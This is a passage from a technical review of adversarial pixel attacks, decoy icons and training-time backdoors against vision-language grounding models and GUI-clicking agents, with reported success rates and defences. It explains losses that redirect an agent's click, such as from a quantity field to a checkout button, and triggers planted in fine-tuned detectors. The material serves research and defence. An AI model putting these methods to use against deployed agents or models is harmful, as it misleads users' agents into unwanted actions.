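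The embedding attack takes little compute because it doesn't use the language model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) applied the same idea to four newer models. Their untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output away from the original, and their targeted attack pulls it towards the output for a second photograph. They paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with another and ran 50 steps. Each model then described the altered image in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the meaning had changed or, for targeted attacks, whether the description fitted the second photograph.

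| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255, which is more than three times the limit in the MiniGPT-v2 experiments. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the attacks nearly always spoiled the description but almost never produced the one the attacker wanted. The untargeted rates may be somewhat inflated, because a judge can count two acceptable descriptions of the same photograph as different. Zini and colleagues give no rate for unaltered images.

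Zini and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder took about 100 seconds per image, while their attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. This suggests another reason the token attack on MiniGPT-v2 might have been weaker, since its gradients also had to pass through a language model. But they asked Qwen2.5-VL only for descriptions, so their results do not show how far the boxes would have moved.

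Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue that an attack's success depends on the language model, not the encoder. They altered 200 MS COCO photographs by up to 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." They classed 38 images as susceptible, because the encoder attack reached a low loss and "coconut" appeared in the model's description, and 153 as resistant. They tracked the rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 possible tokens. Where the visual features enter the language model, the attack had raised the word's rank by 5,724 places for susceptible images and 3,619 for resistant ones. At the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places above its rank on the clean photographs for susceptible images, but 1,580 places below it for resistant ones.

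The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are correlational and cover one model and one target. They also defined the resistant images as those on which the encoder attack failed to reach a low loss, so the groups were already separated by how the encoder responded to the attack. They report that once the model has written "A", the rank of "coconut" is exactly 3,488 for every photograph, attacked or not, which suggests that this measurement did not depend on the image.

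If a language model does resist giving unlikely answers, this resistance would probably protect box coordinates less than descriptions. An attacker who wants "coconut" in the description of a bedroom must make the model write a strange word, but an attacker who wants the box moved from the red cup to the blue one only needs the model to write different, equally ordinary digits.

### Using text to choose where to attack

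Attackers without the target's weights have a further difficulty, because different models rely on different parts of an image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared the fifth of image patches most important to LLaVA with the fifth ranked highest by CLIP's own attention, and found an IoU of only 0.112. When they instead selected the patches that contributed most to CLIP's similarity between the image and a caption, the IoU rose to 0.223. They therefore used text to decide where to concentrate the perturbation.

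Their attack, GDA, first gets a short caption from GPT-4o and computes a map $M$ of how much each pixel's region contributes to the match with that caption. It then sets a separate budget for each pixel:

$$\varepsilon(u,v) = r\varepsilon + \frac{M(u,v)}{\sum_{u',v'} M(u',v')}\,(1-r)\,\varepsilon R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the number of pixels, $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and $r$, the share of the budget spread evenly, is 0.2 by default. The 8/255 is therefore an average and not a limit. If the map gave equal weight to a tenth of the image and none to the rest, values in that tenth could change by up to 65.6/255. Real maps are smoother, but the rival attacks had to keep every value within 8/255. By most standard measures of image quality, GDA's images were nonetheless as close to the originals as those of its rivals.

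The loss pushes the image's vector away from the caption's and the image's visual features away from their original values. For a third, local term, the attack extracts noun phrases such as "red cup" from the caption, finds the patches most relevant to each phrase, and pushes their features away from their clean average. The phrase's own vector does not appear in this term, so the term does not measure how well the patches match the words.

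On LLaVA, pushing only the visual features away made 39.0% of descriptions fail. Adding the caption term raised the failure rate to 44.2%, the local term to 48.8% and the uneven budget to 55.4%. Much of the effect thus came from general damage to the features, although the caption made the attack stronger. The full method made 39.0% of descriptions fail on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. To attack commercial models, Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation on three CLIP models at once and varied the input during optimisation. GDA then succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4, where the best earlier attack reached 63.7%. In these tests, another model judged whether the description still suited the original image.

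GDA's effect on question answering is smaller than the models' average failure rate of 64.5% under the attack suggests, because the same models already failed on 41.4% of questions about clean images. Despite the attack's name, Zhang and colleagues never asked a model for a box and tested only descriptions, classifications and answers.

### Turning one object into another

In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to change the meaning of one object in a picture and leave the rest alone. The usual patch features are poorly suited to this because attention mixes information from many patches. The feature for a patch showing a red cup may also describe a laptop elsewhere in the picture. Before this mixing, the attention layer computes a value vector for each patch, which holds what that patch will contribute to the others. In one photograph, the highest similarity to the word "dog"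 was 0.28 among the value vectors and 0.22 among the ordinary patch features.

The attacker names the object's current description $t$ and a replacement $t'$. V-Attack first refines the value vectors with a further round of attention among themselves. It then selects the set $I$ of vectors whose similarity to $t$ is above the midpoint between the lowest and the highest, and maximises

$$\sum_{i\in I}\big[\cos(v_i, t') - \cos(v_i, t)\big]$$

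This is the flip condition for shared embeddings applied to one part of the image, because each term is the margin by which the replacement outscores the current description.

The attack used three CLIP models as surrogates for the target models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ran for 200 steps. GPT-4o chose an object and a replacement for each of 300 MS COCO photographs. It also scored the target models' outputs as 1 for a complete substitution, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Unlike simple success rates, the averages below therefore include half credit for partial substitutions.

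| Model attacked | Descriptions | Questions about the object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.504 | 0.453 |
| InternVL | 0.536 | 0.555 |
| DeepseekVL | 0.560 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| Claude-4 | 0.263 | 0.217 |

Over the first four models, V-Attack averaged 0.567 on descriptions and 0.560 on questions, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier method. The paper reports an average gain of 36%, which matches the result for questions, but the gain on descriptions is 26%. Without the step that chooses the right vectors, V-Attack's score for questions on DeepseekVL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

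When a model describes a banana as an apple, it misrecognizes only that object, as DenseCap did when it described plates as windows. Such an error could still change a grounding answer. If the model mistook the red cup for a bottle, the blue cup would be the only cup left to choose. Swapping the two cups directly would be harder, because V-Attack finds the object by its similarity to a word, and "cup" would match both.

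The questions in this test concerned only the altered object, so the scores do not measure how well models could still recognize the rest of the picture. In the published examples, however, GPT-4o still named other objects correctly. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives some independent evidence that the damage can be confined to the targeted object. Perturbations aimed at an image's main object did more harm when the question was about that object.

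### Current models and referring expressions

Other recent work has the same gap. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3 by the similarity of the text the models write. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) measures grounding on RefCOCO+ but tests larger language models only on yes-or-no questions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) also includes a grounding test but attacks Qwen2-VL, Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o only on captioning.

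The MiniGPT-v2 experiments appear to be the only published pixel attacks on REC in a model that writes box coordinates. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested the robustness of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCOg without changing the pixels. A false statement about the object's position lowered the model's score by about 6%.

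## Attacks on models that choose where to click on a screen

Graphical user interface (GUI) agents, which are programs that operate a computer for a user, also depend on turning phrases into coordinates. A grounding model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "change the quantity" and outputs the coordinates of the matching field as text. Software then converts the text to numbers and clicks there, so a click in the wrong place may submit a form or buy something.

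Most of the pixel attacks on these models target OS-Atlas and UGround, two 7-billion-parameter models built on the multimodal language model Qwen2-VL. UGround outputs a single point, such as (450, 620), on a scale from 0 to 1000. OS-Atlas outputs the four edges of a box, and the software clicks the centre. The usual test is ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 instructions for desktop, web and mobile screenshots. An answer is correct if the click lands inside the right element, so the score does not use IoU.

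### Noise, small screenshots and the first attacks

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested OS-Atlas, UGround and an older model, SeeClick. Random noise, blur, colour shifts and contrast changes did little harm; the largest drop in accuracy was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas on blurred screenshots. Reducing the screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, the size SeeClick uses, lowered accuracy much more, from 82.33% to 44.85% for OS-Atlas and from 86.81% to 70.20% for UGround.

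Newer models have similar weaknesses. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Perturbed* that showing web pages at 70% zoom lowered the accuracy of three models by 3 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when instructions described a button by its position relative to another element instead of naming it. These models therefore often failed to match an instruction to the right element even without an attack.

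Zhao and colleagues then ran attacks similar to the two that Gao and colleagues had used against MiniGPT-v2, an untargeted embedding attack and a targeted corner attack, with the same budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. The corner covered 0.04% of the screen, making it smaller than most icons and a hundredth of the share in the MiniGPT-v2 experiments.

| Model and resolution | Accuracy before attack | Share of that accuracy lost (untargeted) | Clicks in the corner (targeted) |
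|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, high | 82.33% | 59.00% | 0.43% |
| UGround, high | 86.81% | 41.32% | 9.85% |
| SeeClick, low | 52.07% | 72.73% | 76.33% |
| OS-Atlas, low | 44.85% | 63.37% | 3.66% |
| UGround, low | 70.20% | 70.90% | 23.30% |

The figures for untargeted attacks are relative losses. After the attack, UGround still clicked correctly on about half of the tasks at high resolution and about a fifth at low resolution. The attacks did more damage at low resolution even though a smaller screenshot gives the attacker fewer pixel values to change. Small icons and text are probably so hard to read at low resolution that a slight change is enough to cause an error.

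The targeted results make the two newer models look fairly safe, especially OS-Atlas. Zhao and colleagues suggested that it is harder to force a model to output a chosen box than a chosen point. The tiny target must also have lowered the attack success rates, and later work showed that the choice of loss was another likely reason they were low.

### Why the position of a digit matters

The targeted attack treated the coordinates as ordinary text. Ran and Zhao (2026) pointed out in *MissClick* that the digits of a coordinate have very different effects on a click. In the coordinate 950, changing the first digit by one moves the click 100 units, a tenth of the screen, while the same change to the last digit moves it one unit.

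Suppose a shop's quantity field spans 420 to 480 across the screen, the model correctly answers with its centre, 450, and the checkout button is centred at 850. An attack that changes the answer to 459 still puts the click in the field, while one that changes it to 850 puts the click on the checkout button. A token loss counts one wrong digit in each case. An attacker who maximises that loss can therefore drive it high by making the correct last digit very improbable, which barely moves the click.

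For untargeted attacks, Ran and Zhao replaced the token loss with a distance on the screen. The model normally writes the most probable digit at each step, and this choice has no useful gradient. They therefore used the average digit that the model's probabilities imply. If $p_{k,j}(v)$ is the probability of digit $v$ at position $j$ of coordinate $k$, and that coordinate has $m_k$ digits, the expected coordinate is

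$$\tilde{c}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m_k} 10^{\,m_k-j} \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\, p_{k,j}(v)$$

The attack converts the expected coordinates into a click and uses PGD to maximise its squared distance from the centre of the right element.

To get all the probabilities in one pass, the researchers used teacher forcing, which means they gave the model the correct answer and had it predict each digit as if it had already written the earlier ones. They did this only to compute the perturbation, and in the final test the model wrote its answer without being given the correct digits.

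One might expect a targeted attack to work the same way, by minimising the distance between the expected click and the target. Ran and Zhao give an example of how this can fail. The target's hundreds digit is 5, and the model gives digit 1 a probability of 0.48, digit 8 a probability of 0.16 and digit 9 a probability of 0.36. The expected digit is

$$1(0.48) + 8(0.16) + 9(0.36) = 5$$

By this measure the attack hits its target exactly, but the model writes the most probable digit, which is 1, so the click lands about 400 units from the target.

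This problem is smaller for untargeted attacks because a large shift in the expected digit requires a large shift in the probabilities. Suppose the correct digit is 5 and the attack moves the expected digit to 8. The digit 5 keeps the most probability if all the rest goes to 9, and even then it has only 0.25, so the model will write 9.

Their targeted attack therefore raises the probability of each target digit directly and weights the digits by place value. With $a_{k,j} = 10^{\,m_k-j}$ and target digits $d_{k,j}$, it minimises

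$$\mathcal{L}_T = -\frac{\sum_{k,j} a_{k,j}\,\log p_{k,j}(d_{k,j})}{\sum_{k,j} a_{k,j}}$$

In a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit gets about 90% of the weight, the tens digit 9% and the ones digit 1%.

### The output stage was not safer after all

Ran and Zhao compared these losses on ScreenSpot-v2, again with a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. They counted only tasks that the model had answered correctly before the attack, so their untargeted rates are not directly comparable with the relative losses above. For each targeted attack, they randomly chose another labelled element on the same screen as the target. The median target covered 0.8% of the screen, much more than the earlier corner.

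| Loss | OS-Atlas: untargeted | UGround: untargeted | OS-Atlas: targeted | UGround: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between image features | 58.45% | 42.21% | – | – |
| All tokens of the answer | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Digits only, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Digits weighted by place value | 62.65% | 53.87% | 44.86% | 62.67% |
| Distance of the expected click | 75.07% | 72.93% | 15.73% | 27.59% |

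Attacking the output with the token loss did less damage than attacking the image features, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on MiniGPT-v2. With the expected-click loss, attacking the output did more damage than attacking the features on both models. The token-loss result therefore reflected a poorly chosen loss more than any strength in the output stage. This makes the same explanation more plausible for MiniGPT-v2, though nobody appears to have repeated those experiments with a better loss.

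A loss based on the click directs PGD towards feature changes that move the click, whereas the embedding attack can use much of its allowed perturbation on changes that don't. On UGround, the expected-click attack succeeded 42.48% of the time after 10 steps, about as often as the embedding attack did after 100. In a smaller test, it succeeded 54.34% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 39.25% for the embedding attack at 16/255.

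Weighting digits by place value explains only part of the gain in targeted attacks. Leaving out the tokens that are not digits produced about 70% of the improvement over the token loss on OS-Atlas and 75% on UGround. In OS-Atlas's reference answer, these tokens include a repeat of the instruction and markers around the box. The weighting then added 9.6 points on OS-Atlas and 12.0 on UGround.

Teacher forcing probably limited the targeted attack. When OS-Atlas received the target's earlier digits, its most probable hundreds digit matched the target's 96% of the time, but when it wrote the answer unaided, the match rate was only 58%. For UGround, the figures were 90% and 77%. OS-Atlas has to write four numbers instead of two, and a wrong early digit changes the context for every later one. This supports the earlier suggestion that boxes are harder to dictate than points.

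Every answer under the two new attacks was a valid set of coordinates, so none of the successes were garbled text. In one published example, the attack moved UGround's click from a quantity field to a checkout button. But as with the permuted attack on MiniGPT-v2, the model might have written those digits regardless of what was at that spot. Ran and Zhao report no test with the button removed or with instructions for other elements.

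On OS-Atlas, the targeted attack succeeded on 54.0% of tasks whose correct element was an icon, compared with 39.0% when it was text. Text may be harder to attack because it matches the words of the instruction more strongly than an icon does. But the difference on UGround was only four percentage points, and icons and text also differ in size and shape, which could possibly affect the results.

### Transfer and simple defences

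The attack needs the target model's weights but does not alter them, unlike VisualTrap, which plants a backdoor during training. When Ran and Zhao tested adversarial screenshots made for one model on another, the targeted success rate was only 3.37% from OS-Atlas to UGround and 8.71% in the other direction, even though both models are based on Qwen2-VL.

Untargeted attacks transferred better, at 17.01% and 38.56%. The embedding attack did even better from UGround to OS-Atlas, at 54.72%, almost as high as when it was computed on OS-Atlas itself. Damage to features that the two models share seems to carry over more easily than a perturbation tuned to one model's digits, although the embedding attack reached only 14.16% from OS-Atlas to UGround.

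Ran and Zhao also removed much of the effect by either compressing the screenshot as a JPEG at quality 75 or blurring it slightly before giving it to the model.

| Model and treatment | Accuracy without attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
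| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Some of the remaining untargeted successes are errors that compression or blur would cause without an attack. However, the attacker did not know about either treatment, and Ran and Zhao state that the results do not establish robustness against an attacker who did. The adversarial illusions on ImageBind regained most of their success once the attack included an approximation of JPEG. Blur is easier to include than JPEG because it is differentiable. An adaptive attack on screenshots might also recover much of its success, but nobody has reported one for these models.

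### Decoys instead of perturbations

An outsider can seldom change every pixel on someone's screen or obtain a commercial model's weights. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, tried a method that needs neither. Given the screenshot, a language model proposes an icon to add and where to put it. The system retrieves a similar real icon from a large collection and pastes it onto the screenshot, rejecting any icon that overlaps the correct element too much or resembles it too closely. It then checks where a model clicks, keeps the most promising version and adds more icons. The search runs for up to five rounds of three attempts each.

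The decoys were developed on one of two open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B or GUI-Owl-7B, and tested on 19 models in total. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, decoys developed on UI-TARS-1.5-7B caused a wrong click on 22.24% of the screenshots, compared with about 3% for random icons. In 15.3% of cases the click landed on a decoy. Decoys developed on GUI-Owl-7B caused a wrong click on 21.91% of the screenshots.

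These rates count a screenshot as a success if any of up to 15 altered versions worked, so they are not directly comparable with the transfer rates for a single perturbed image. The first round alone reached 7.03%. The near-identical results from two source models still suggest that the decoys depend little on one model's internal features.

The decoys also reveal more about matching than the pixel attacks do, because the correct element stays visible and undamaged while the model chooses another object that seems to fit the instruction. In further attempts after the first success on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model clicked a decoy 22.73% of the time, compared with 0.75% for random icons. The evidence is limited because a decoy may make the instruction ambiguous. The similarity filter compares only pictures, not how well each one fits the words, and Yang and colleagues report no test of whether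 people would still choose the original element.

### Locating an element without writing digits

Some newer models avoid digits altogether. In the design that Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, introduced, the model writes a special placeholder token where the coordinates would normally go. The token's final vector contains information from the instruction and the screenshot. A small network, the action head, compares this vector with the features of every image patch. If $z$ is the projected vector of the placeholder and $z_i$ that of patch $i$, the patch's weight is

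$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(z^\top z_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The patches with the highest weights become candidates for the click. In training, every patch that touches the correct element counts as right, so the model is not penalised for choosing a different point on the same button.

A second, smaller model can then check the candidates. It receives the screenshot with a red circle around one proposed point and judges whether that point fulfils the instruction. The system tries up to 20 candidates in order of weight and accepts the first that passes a confidence threshold.

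*V2P* (2025) builds on GUI-Actor and adds a training penalty for attention on irrelevant parts of the screen. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) instead uses the attention maps already inside the language model.

Removing the digits removes the place-value weakness, but it does not follow that these models are harder to attack. The action head gives the attacker a differentiable score for every part of the screen. To move a click from the quantity field to the checkout button, an attacker with the weights could maximise

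$$\log\sum_{i\in T} a_i - \log\sum_{i\in G} a_i$$

where $T$ contains the button's patches and $G$ the field's. This is the margin between two regions, so the attack would act directly on the association step. It would also avoid most of the trouble with teacher forcing, because the location comes from one vector and not from a series of digits that depend on one another.

The checking model might stop some of these attacks. If the right element were still among the candidates, the checker could reject the wrong one and then accept the right one. An attacker who knew about the checker would have to fool both models with the same altered screenshot, perhaps by adding the checker's loss to the attack objective. Targeted attacks transferred poorly between OS-Atlas and UGround, which suggests that an attack built against only the first model would often not fool the checker.

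No one appears to have published a pixel attack on a coordinate-free head. Ran and Zhao mention GUI-Actor but attack only models that write coordinates, and Yang and colleagues do not name it among their targets. GUI-Actor might well click on a convincing decoy too.

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can upload one image, such as a product photo, to a page whose layout and other contents keep changing. The attacker perturbs the image by up to 32/255 to make an agent open a web address of the attacker's choice. Under these conditions, earlier attacks succeeded about 4% to 11% of the time, and the new attack reached 32.60% on OS-Atlas.

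Part of the loss rewards concentrating the agent's attention on the attacker's image. Without that part, the attack's success rate was 28.04% on OS-Atlas, and on LLaVA it fell from 50.07% to 42.62%. Influencing attention therefore helped the attacker, although the output in this test was a command to open an address, not a click. In those models, attention is one step in producing the written answer, whereas in GUI-Actor the attention weights determine where the click goes, so an attack that shifted them enough would move the click directly.

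## Backdoors planted in grounding models

The attacks described so far use inputs that make a normally trained model fail. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the failure in advance by controlling some of the training data or the fine-tuning. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern. A backdoored model might find both cups and the laptop in the desk photograph as well as a clean model does, but box the laptop for every phrase when a certain sticker is on its lid.

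In general terms, the attacker trains the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum L\big(\theta,\ x,\ t,\ y\big) + \lambda \sum L\big(\theta,\ x\oplus\delta,\ t,\ y^*\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer for image $x$ and text $t$, $x\oplus\delta$ is the image with the trigger, $y^*$ is the attacker's answer and $\lambda$ sets how much the second sum counts. The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, so a user who tests it before use will probably notice nothing. PGD, by contrast, keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image.

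### Prompt modules in Grounding DINO and GLIP

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) presents TrAP, an attack that planted backdoors in Grounding DINO and GLIP. In its scenario, a user with a few hundred labelled images pays someone else to adapt the detector to those images. The contractor uses prompt tuning, which adds short lists of trainable vectors to the network's inputs and leaves its original weights unchanged. TrAP adds these vectors to every layer of the image encoder and to each category name in the text. It also adds a small network that adjusts the text vectors to the image. Together, these additions have about 0.2 million parameters.

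The trigger is a patch one tenth the width and height of the object it sits on. In the main test, the attacker tries to make the model give every patched object one chosen label, such as "bus". The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for Grounding DINO on six small datasets. Success is the share of patched objects that received the chosen label.

| Dataset | Original model, clean images | Backdoored, clean images | Backdoored, patched images | Success |
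|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 79% |
| Aquarium | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 88% |
| Aerial drone | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 83% |
| Shellfish | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 75% |
| Thermal | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 92% |
| Mushrooms | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 100% |

The backdoored model was more accurate on clean images than the original in every case, because the same tuning also adapted it to the user's task. It was only slightly less accurate than a model tuned without a backdoor. On the vehicle images, tuning only the text side without a backdoor reached 66.8, about two points more than TrAP.

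The 100% success rate on mushrooms overstates how well the attack works. An attack counts as successful if the detector gives the object the attacker's label with a confidence above 0.5, even if it also gives the correct label a higher score. This may be why accuracy fell by only eight points. The test set had just five images, and in one published example the model gave a mushroom the attacker's label without any patch.

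On GLIP, the attack's success rate ranged from 84% to 96% on the four datasets where the paper's two tables agree to within one percentage point. The tables give different accuracies for the aerial and mushroom images.

Raj and Arora also trained triggers to hide objects. They report 100% success on nearly every dataset, but warn that this figure can mislead because it counts any object detected with confidence below 0.5 as hidden. A version that tuned only the text side also scored 100% on buses, although its average precision was 78.6 with or without the patch. TrAP's average precision fell from 83.5 to 6.8 when the patch was added, which is much better evidence of an attack. In 94.4% of attempts, a third kind of trigger made the detector report a bus where there was none.

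These detectors received lists of category names, so the experiments show them matching a region to the wrong name. The experiments do not test whether a trigger could make a detector choose the wrong bus in an image with two.

### Rephrasing the target word

As a possible defence, Raj and Arora changed the word "bus" in the text given to the backdoored detector. They also tried patch dropping, which divides the image into small squares and blacks out a random share of them.

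| Defence on the vehicle images | mAP, clean images | mAP, patched images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 15.1 | 79% |
| "Buses" | 64.0 | 24.3 | 71% |
| "Omnibus" | 63.5 | 30.3 | 49% |
| "A Bus" | 62.9 | 29.4 | 4% |
| 10% of squares dropped | 61.9 | 14.4 | 79% |
| 20% of squares dropped | 58.7 | 13.5 | 75% |
| 50% of squares dropped | 43.9 | 9.4 | 63% |

Adding the word "a" almost eliminated the attacker's successes, yet the trigger still cut accuracy from 62.9 to 29.4. The patch is too small to have caused this drop by covering the objects, and with the text-only version of the attack, accuracy was 61.4 with or without a patch. "Omnibus" and "A Bus" left almost the same accuracy on patched images, although their success rates differed by a factor of twelve. The trigger therefore seems to have two effects. It stops a motorcycle from matching "motorcycle" properly, whatever word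 is used for a bus, and it makes the motorcycle more likely to match the particular wording used in training.

Raj and Arora suggest that the backdoor overfitted to the exact prompt "Bus", but the confidence threshold could also explain the result. If the longer label "a bus" lowered the detector's confidence in all its bus detections, many false ones could drop below 0.5 and no longer count, even if "a bus" still scored highest. Mean average precision on clean images would hardly change, as was observed, because it depends on how detections rank and has no such fixed threshold. Counting how often "a bus" scored highest on patched objects, at any confidence, would distinguish the two explanations.

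The rephrasing test alone therefore can't show where the false link is stored, but training parts of the model separately gives some evidence. On the vehicle images, tuning only the text side of Grounding DINO gave 8% success, tuning only the image side gave 64%, and tuning both gave 79%. Raj and Arora also trained a backdoor by changing only the feature enhancer, the layers in which Grounding DINO first combines image and text, and reached 67%. On GLIP, tuning only the text side gave 77%. The link can evidently be stored in the image features, the text vectors or the layers that join them, depending on which parts the attacker trains.

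Some of the attack's success may come from the patch itself. TrAP optimises the patch together with the prompts, so it could partly act as an ordinary adversarial patch that would also fool a model without the backdoor. Raj and Arora do not report testing it on the original detector. But a backdoor triggered by a plain checkerboard still succeeded 48% of the time, which suggests that the tuned prompts matter a good deal.

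Rephrasing lowers accuracy only slightly, but it is a fragile defence. The user doesn't know which word the attacker chose, rewording to "buses" barely helped, and Raj and Arora expect that training on several wordings would restore the attack. Patch dropping is worse. Blacking out half the image reduced the attack's success rate by 16 points, but it cut accuracy on clean images by 21 points and made accuracy on patched images even lower. A third defence, PAD, is designed to find and mask suspicious patches. It often masked parts of the real objects instead, and the attack's success rate rose from 48% to 50%.

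TrAP leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the added vectors would restore the original detector. The user would then lose the gain from tuning, which is small on the vehicle images but about 20 points on the aquarium images.

### A different trigger for every image

TrAP's attacker must choose one label during training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, removed this restriction for multimodal language models that output boxes as text. Their attacker can describe any object in a new image, and a separate network turns the image and the description into a faint pattern over the whole image. The model then boxes the described object whatever the user asks for. In one example, the user asks for the French fries and the attacker's target is the hamburger.

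The attacker fine-tunes the model and this network together, then publishes the model for others to download. By default, 5% of the training images carry a pattern, and each of these is paired with a question about one object and the bounding box of another. The table shows results on validation images. An attack succeeds if the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the box of the attacker's object. For ShowUI, a set of web page screenshots, the centre of the predicted box must instead fall inside the target. Arrows run from the clean-image accuracy of a model without the backdoor to that of the backdoored model.

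| Dataset | LLaVA: success | LLaVA: accuracy | InternVL: success | InternVL: accuracy | Ferret: success | Ferret: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% | 82.1 → 80.7% | 66.9% | 90.3 → 89.5% | 48.9% | 87.5 → 85.3% |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% | 69.6 → 71.4% | 68.1% | 85.2 → 84.1% | 40.7% | 80.8 → 78.5% |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3% | 78.0 → 77.6% | 50.2% | 86.7 → 84.6% | 35.3% | 83.9 → 81.7% |
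| ShowUI | 25.7% | 63.7 → 61.0% | 32.3% | 76.7 → 75.7% | 34.7% | 79.0 → 77.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the gap from 100% to the many objects and descriptions that the model had never seen in training. Web pages are harder because one page may contain hundreds of possible targets. Clean accuracy fell by less than three points in all these tests, though it fell by 4.2 points for Ferret on RefCOCO+ testB. With only 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was about five points lower.

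The attack apparently works even when the attacker's object is the same kind of thing as the object the user asked for. On the testA splits, whose phrases all describe people, InternVL boxed the attacker's object 66.7% of the time for RefCOCO and 71.2% for RefCOCO+. If the targets came from the same splits, the model was boxing one person when the user had asked for another. The permuted attack on MiniGPT-v2, which did not change the model's weights, succeeded for about 30% of phrases.

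It is less clear that the model matches the attacker's description to the picture. Li and colleagues also tested the pattern without the photograph, and success on RefCOCO fell only from 66.9% to 63.0%, so the target's position must be recoverable from the pattern itself. The pattern might contain a faint outline of the scene in which the model finds the object, or it might encode the coordinates. In the second case, the model would output a box that the attacker's network had already computed, without matching words to regions.

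Two further observations bear on this question but do not settle it. In a single published example, the image encoder's attention moved from the man the user had asked for towards the attacker's target, a woman in pink. When the attacker described an object that was not in the image, the model's accuracy on the user's request dropped by more than 50 points on every dataset. The pattern can therefore override the user's phrase even when the attacker's description matches nothing in the image.

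### How much the planted weights add

To check that the backdoor was necessary, Li and colleagues attacked models without it, using only altered images. On InternVL with RefCOCO, training only the pattern network gave a 4.2% success rate and PGD gave 5.4%, compared with 66.9% for the full attack. On LLaVA, both methods reached 3.9%, compared with 58.9% for the full attack.

The planted weights clearly matter, but the PGD comparison probably exaggerates how much. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, half of what Gao and colleagues allowed on MiniGPT-v2. It divided that limit into 50 equal steps, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. On ShowUI, the attack succeeded 3.7% to 5.0% of the time, far less often than Ran and Zhao's place-value loss did on other screen models. A stronger perturbation would make the comparison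 fairer.

Common defences did little against IAG. Two methods that check a model's internal features for signs of poisoning left the attack's success rate almost unchanged, and after one of them it rose from 50.2% to 54.2% on RefCOCOg. Smoothing filters, lower numerical precision and a repair method made for image-text models also had almost no effect. Further training on clean data reduced success on RefCOCO by only 3.3 points. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered it from 66.9% to 58.3%, but also cut clean accuracy from 89.5% to 75.0%. The same compression had stopped most of the pixel attacks on OS-Atlas and UGround. A likely reason is that IAG trains the model to respond to its patterns, so they need not depend on fine detail the way ordinary perturbations often do.

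### A patch that attracts every click

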